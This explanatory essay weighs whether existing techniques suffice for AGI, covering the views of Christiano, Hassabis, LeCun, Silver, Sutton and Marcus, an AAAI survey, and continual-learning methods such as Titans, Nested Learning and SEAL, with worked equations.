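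He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, mainly because nobody had a convincing argument against it. He also thought that the previous 30 years had favoured learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power over methods that require people to understand thinking first. He guessed that someone forced in 1990 to describe a concrete way to build AGI could easily have given a 10–20% chance to roughly the same family of methods. A 10% chance was enough for his purpose, which was to persuade safety researchers to prepare for such a system, but it is far from a prediction that existing techniques are enough.

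His case has grown stronger since. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built from sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The reader has to say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar alone can't determine it, and the test seemed to require common sense. By 2019 language models with some extra training on such sentences were right more than 90% of the time. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which recounts this history.

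Many people also thought Go was beyond the methods of the day before AlphaGo, and they thought the same of the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 for a few months in 2026. In each case, a larger or better-assembled system then passed the test.

### From closed gaps to open ones

The argument from this record is that earlier gaps closed without a new idea, so the remaining ones will too. This works only if the remaining gaps resemble the earlier ones. The sentences in Levesque's test are short and have definite answers, and the internet contains a huge amount of text about whether objects fit into other objects. Go and ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a clear result. Learning a job over several months has none of these advantages. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, as early as 1989, and it persists even though networks have since become many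 millions of times larger.

Even if existing techniques have often closed single gaps, they may not close all the gaps that remain. Suppose four abilities are missing, and existing techniques have an 84% chance of producing each one. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance of producing all four is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. The chance is higher if the gaps are related, for instance if a system that could keep learning would also remember and plan better.

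It is also hard to agree on which past advances count as new parts. *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that reasoning models and tool use arrived after GPT-4, and asks where the field would be if people had said three years ago that they needed nothing else. That is a fair warning against declaring the list of parts complete. But reasoning models came largely from applying reinforcement learning to language models that write out their intermediate steps, and both methods existed before GPT-4, so a supporter of Christiano's view could cite the same advance as evidence for it.

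### Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs

In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). The possible breakthroughs he named were continual learning (learning new things after initial training without losing the old), better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He left open whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but said that if pushed, he would probably expect the breakthroughs to be needed.

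He was surer that large foundation models will be a key component of the final system. For him, the only open question is whether it will need any others. He is also open to systems that combine networks with hand-written parts. When asked whether a system with a lot of hard-coded material could be AGI, he first said no, then said it depends on how much, and gave AlphaGo and AlphaFold as examples of hybrids that had worked. But he thinks the system must be able to learn in any domain, because he regards learning as almost the definition of intelligence.

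Hassabis explained long-term planning with the example of a student who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. He thinks such planning requires a world model, and he sees video generators as a step towards one because they have learned some intuitive physics. Present systems can plan only over short periods.

In New Delhi the following month, he added consistency to the list and called current systems "jagged intelligences" because their ability is uneven. Sharma reports him saying that human experts don't usually fail at easier versions of problems in their own field.

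Of these gaps, jaggedness is probably the least likely to need a new idea. Companies train their models hardest where a computer can check the answers, so uneven training may explain much of the uneven ability. If so, broader training could reduce it. Consistency also affects planning. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step plan about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Unreliable steps may therefore explain some of what looks like an inability to plan, though a more reliable agent could still choose a bad plan.

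### Has DeepMind's position changed?

By April, Hassabis had moved slightly towards the view that the parts are known. In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said there was about an even chance that AGI needs one or two more big ideas (published in Korean as OKKY's *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*). He still described continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved, and expected AGI to require all of them, according to a transcript in Glasp's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026).

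His forecasts moved much further:

| Date of interview | Forecast for AGI | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031–2034 |
| April 2026 | Around 2030 | 2030 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

The last forecast comes from a profile in Mint, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, in which Hassabis says, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He kept his demanding definition of AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) links his growing confidence partly to progress with agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

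A shorter forecast doesn't mean that he thinks any of the missing ideas have been found. He might expect researchers to find them soon, or he might have decided that they aren't needed. His forecasts have also moved in both directions. In January 2025 he guessed three to five years, but the estimate he gave at Davos a year later was longer.

Koray Kavukcuoglu has said less about what is missing. When he took over Google DeepMind in August, he promised to "double down" on Gemini models and frontier research, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. That commits him to building on foundation models, but to little else. He later remarked that the basic methods have changed much less than the problems they solve. This fits Christiano's view rather well, but he was describing how Gemini has improved so far and made no prediction about continual learning.

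### LeCun and the falling pen

Yann LeCun thinks large language models are the wrong base to build on. He left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs in Paris, which has raised over a billion dollars. In July 2026 he told the RAISE conference that large language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He accepts that they are good at programming, mathematics and writing. But according to Infobae's *El exjefe de IA de Meta lanza una alternativa a ChatGPT* (2026), he objects that they cannot handle data from the real world, so they are not a path even to animal intelligence.

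In DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, LeCun illustrates this by standing a pen on its tip. He explains that even a small child knows the pen will fall if released, but nobody can say in which direction. He says a language model would offer a single prediction, which would probably be wrong.

The objection applies better to models that predict a single value than to models that predict probabilities. Suppose the pen is equally likely to fall left or right, and a network has to predict its final position as a number, with −1 for left and 1 for right. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction is 0, which means the pen stays upright, and this never happens. Networks that predict video in this way produce blurred pictures for the same reason. A language model, however, gives a probability to every possible next word, so it can give "left" and "right" 50%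 each. Its difficulty with the physical world must come from something else, such as how little of that world people describe in text.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of the future itself. In a simple form, the loss is

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the present scene, y is the scene that follows, a is the action, E is a network that summarises a scene, and P is a network that predicts the next summary. E can learn to record that the pen has fallen and leave out the direction, because a detail that P cannot predict only adds to the loss. There is an easy way to cheat. If E gives the same summary for every scene, the loss is 0 and the network has learned nothing. Some versions prevent this by taking E(y) from a slowly changing copy of the network, which is close to the DQN's target network.

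This resembles MuZero's learned model, which also ignores details that don't matter. But MuZero used rewards to decide what matters, while JEPA can learn from ordinary video without rewards. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan a robot arm's movements in laboratories that weren't in its training data, and the arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects about 65–80% of the time. DeepMind's Gemini-based robots pick and place objects with success rates in the same range, though in different tests, so the results so far don't favour either JEPA or Gemini as a base.

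LeCun's programme draws on an older idea, that a system can learn by imagining. tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima* traces the recent interest in this idea to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Dreamer, a later system from Google, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by imagining the consequences of its choices. LeCun published the plan for JEPA in 2022, and world models are older still, so his programme does not obviously conflict with the claim that existing techniques are enough. If AMI Labs succeeds, he will have been right that language models were the wrong base, but a supporter of the strong claim could reply that the right parts had been available for years.

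### Silver, Sutton and learning from experience

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they learn from data that people produced. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which predicts that agents will learn mainly from what happens when they act. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, such an agent would keep adapting for months or years and would use a world model to predict the results of its actions. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world. For example, a fitness assistant's rewards might depend on a user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps.

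Silver left DeepMind late in 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that by September 2026 the company was valued at $5 billion and planned to use the same methods as DeepMind's game-playing programs. The new hires include Junhyuk Oh, who led DeepMind's work on the machine-discovered learning rule. The valuation shows that investors trust Silver's record, but it does not show that the methods will work outside games.

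DeepMind's own results on this are mixed. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that started from human games, as Silver's view predicts. But AlphaStar was much weaker without human data, and the DQN scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Learning from experience seems to work best where rewards are frequent or where practice requires few resources. Companies also now train language models with reinforcement learning after training them on text, so the choice between human data and experience is less stark than Silver's criticism suggests.

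Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and the two founders call the use of synthetic data "a big mistake". Their reasoning rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that will need correcting as conditions change. If they are right, a larger frozen model would still fall out of date, though more slowly. The hypothesis is also a reason not to rely on practice in simulated worlds such as those of Genie 3, because the agent will eventually meet something that the simulator left out.

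### Marcus and the two Hassabises

Hassabis and Marcus are closer than their public disagreements suggest. Hassabis is open to hybrid systems, and Marcus favours joining neural networks to symbolic methods (explicit rules and facts). They differ mainly over when AGI will arrive. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) contrasts the forecast Hassabis gave at Stanford, 2030 give or take a year, with the five to ten years he had given at Davos a few months earlier. Marcus agrees with the Davos forecast, shares Hassabis's definition of AGI, and expects no AGI this decade.

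Marcus has a point about the definition. At Davos, Hassabis said that AGI must be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or start a new kind of art, and to control a body as well as an athlete. He said present systems were "nowhere near" that level of creativity. It is fair to ask what changed between January and the summer. But an inconsistency between two forecasts doesn't show which is better, and Marcus gives no separate evidence that the later date is right.

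All of these people say that something is missing, but they would accept different things as proof of success:

| Person | Preferred base | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A foundation model, probably with additions | Every cognitive ability people have, including the invention of new theories and kinds of art |
| LeCun | A world model that predicts abstract summaries | A machine that understands the physical world well enough to do household chores |
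| Silver | Reinforcement learning from the agent's own experience | Superhuman knowledge that no person supplied |
| Sutton | An agent that never stops learning | Continual adaptation to a world too large to model |
| Marcus | Networks joined to symbolic methods | The same demanding definition as Hassabis |

A robot that could do the dishes in any kitchen would be a major success for LeCun but would meet only part of Hassabis's definition. A program that discovered new mathematics without any human examples would please Silver, but LeCun could dismiss it as another success on a well-defined problem. LeCun has also set himself an early test, as he plans to spend the rest of 2026 refining AMI Labs' model and to begin using it in 2027, at first in industry.

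### What researchers say in surveys

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question was about scaling, though people often cite this figure as a verdict on existing techniques. A researcher could believe that larger language models will never be enough on their own, but that language models combined with search, reinforcement learning and a better memory would be. That researcher would be among the 76% and still hold the strong claim. The word "scaling" is also ambiguous. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he includes innovation when he talks about scaling up.

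On a more relevant question, more than 60% of the panel's respondents thought that human-level reasoning would need a large contribution from symbolic methods. Those methods are older than deep learning, so this answer supports combination, particularly Marcus's kind. However, some respondents might answer differently now, because general language models have since reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad without symbolic proof-checking during the contest. A better survey would have respondents judge whether a method already in use could close each particular gap, such as continual learning.

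### Continual learning as a test case

Continual learning is a good test of the disagreement because nearly everyone involved agrees that it is missing. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models before founding Core Automation, also regards it as one of the last missing pieces. He says people have no separate learning mode and do everything at once. A language model, by contrast, learns during training and is then used with its weights frozen.

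Engineers partly make up for this with notes. The model can write down what it has learned and reread it later, or software can find relevant documents and add them to the model's context (retrieval). This works well for facts. For example, an assistant that notes that a customer wants prices in euros will use euros on the next invoice.

Notes work less well for skills. DeepMind could have left AlphaGo Zero's network untrained and saved the result of every search in a file. The file would have helped only when the same position came up again, and after the opening nearly every position in Go is new. DeepMind instead trained the network on those results, which changed its weights and improved the program's play in positions it had never seen. A surgeon's notes would be of limited use to a beginner for much the same reason.

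Still, the difference is one of degree. A language model can generalise from its notes in a way that a file of Go positions cannot. DeepMind's AdA learned to play new games with its weights fixed, and GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3 while carrying its own reasoning forward. But these were fairly small worlds. In a job that lasts for years, all the model's experience would have to pass through a limited context, and the model would have to identify which note to look for before it could use that note.

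Hassabis described Google's Personal Intelligence, which gives Gemini access to a user's data, as "baby steps". He wants a method that changes the model itself over time, and said in January that nobody had found one. He cited AlphaZero as an example of continual learning in a narrow field, and hopes to combine such methods with foundation models.

The obvious approach, to keep training the model on whatever it encounters, would cause forgetting and make the model harder to trust. A company tests a model before releasing it, and the results would no longer apply to a model whose weights had kept changing since. Users could also teach it false or harmful things, by accident or on purpose.

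### A memory that learns while it reads

In *Titans* (2025), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google built a model in which one part keeps learning after training. The part is a small network that serves as a memory. As the model reads, it turns each token into a key and a value, and the memory learns to return the value when it receives the key. The size of the error measures how surprising the token is, so surprising tokens change the memory most:

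S_t = ηS_{t−1} − θ∇‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

M_t = (1 − α)M_{t−1} + S_t

where M is the memory's weights, k and v are the key and value, ∇ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and S is the change to make. The numbers θ, η and α set how fast the memory learns, how long one surprise goes on affecting it, and how fast it forgets.

For example, a memory might have a single weight of 0.5 and receive a key of 1 and a value of 2. It returns 0.5, so it is wrong by 1.5 and the gradient is −3. If θ is 0.1 and nothing is left over from earlier surprises, S is 0.3. If α is 0.02, the new weight is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.79, so the memory will return 0.79 for the same key next time, which is closer to 2. If the value had been 0.5, there would have been no surprise, and the weight would have faded to 0.49.

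Titans could handle more than two million tokens of context, and it found facts hidden in very long documents more accurately than the models the team compared it with. But most of the model stays frozen, and the memory normally starts afresh with each new document, so what it learns from one document doesn't carry over to the next.

The same group extended the idea in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary language model has parts that change with every token and parts that never change after training. The new design, called Hope, adds blocks that update at various speeds in between. While reading a long novel, a fast block might pick up a new character's name and a slow one might adjust to the writer's style. A version with 1.3 billion weights averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a standard transformer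 of the same size. Titans was less than a point behind Hope, though. The tests also measure what a model can do straight after training, so they give little evidence of whether it would still be improving after six months of work.

### A model that trains on its own notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a more direct approach called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. It then trains on these statements, which permanently changes its weights, and answers questions without seeing the passage again. It learns to write more useful statements through reinforcement learning, which rewards those that lead to better answers.

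| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and statements the model wrote | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements GPT-4.1 wrote | 46.3% |
| The passage and statements the model wrote after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so putting information into the weights takes more than showing it to the model again. After reinforcement learning, SEAL's model, with seven billion weights, wrote slightly better study material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote for it. But when the model took in one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse, the same catastrophic forgetting that the Atari networks had shown.

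Sutton believes this problem is "totally curable", using the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The published evidence for that algorithm mostly concerns a different problem. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed that a network that learns a long series of tasks can lose its ability to learn new ones. In a series of 2,000 tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last. Continual backprop prevents this decline by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to random values, but this doesn't by itself protect what the network has stored in the others. Sutton may well be right that related ideas will cure forgetting too, but he has not yet shown it for a large language model.

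None of these three methods depends on a wholly new part. Titans uses fast-changing weights, which researchers have studied since the 1980s, and corrects its memory with a version of a learning rule from 1960. SEAL combines ordinary training, reinforcement learning and self-generated data. Continual backprop adds regular resets to the standard training method. Each method adds something new to known parts and has been partly successful.

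### When a combination counts as a breakthrough

Suppose that in 2028 a system derived from Titans and SEAL learns a job over a year without losing its old skills. Hassabis could call it the one further breakthrough the field had needed, while Christiano could say that the same system contained no qualitatively new idea.

The transformer, which nearly everyone calls a breakthrough, has the same ambiguity. Hassabis gives it as an example of the blue-sky architectures that Google and DeepMind have invented, but most of its parts were already known when *Attention Is All You Need* introduced it in 2017. Researchers had been using attention, which lets a network weigh some words more than others, for about three years. They also had connections that skip layers and methods that keep signals to a standard scale. The new step was to remove the part that read words one at a time and rely on attention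 instead.

A result built entirely from existing techniques can still be a breakthrough, because that depends on how much it surprised people and how much it made possible. If "existing" means in use by March 2026, then fast-changing memories, replay of old data, reinforcement learning and JEPA all qualify. A solution to continual learning built from them would support the strong claim, even if Hassabis called it a breakthrough. If the solution needed a learning rule that nobody had tried by then, the strong claim would be false, but the middle claim could still be true.

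A cutoff date determines which parts count as already known but, as with the DQN, it doesn't show how long combining them will take. The parts needed for continual learning might all exist already, but they can be combined in a great many ways, and researchers have been working on catastrophic forgetting since 1989.

A fair test of any one combination would resemble an ablation. Two copies of a model would do the same job for six months with the same notes, but only one could change its weights. Researchers would then test both copies on new problems from the job and on everything the model could do at the start. A method would close the gap that Hassabis, Sutton and Tworek all describe if the copy using it did much better on the new problems and at least as well on the original abilities. Titans, Hope and SEAL have each passed much easier tests.
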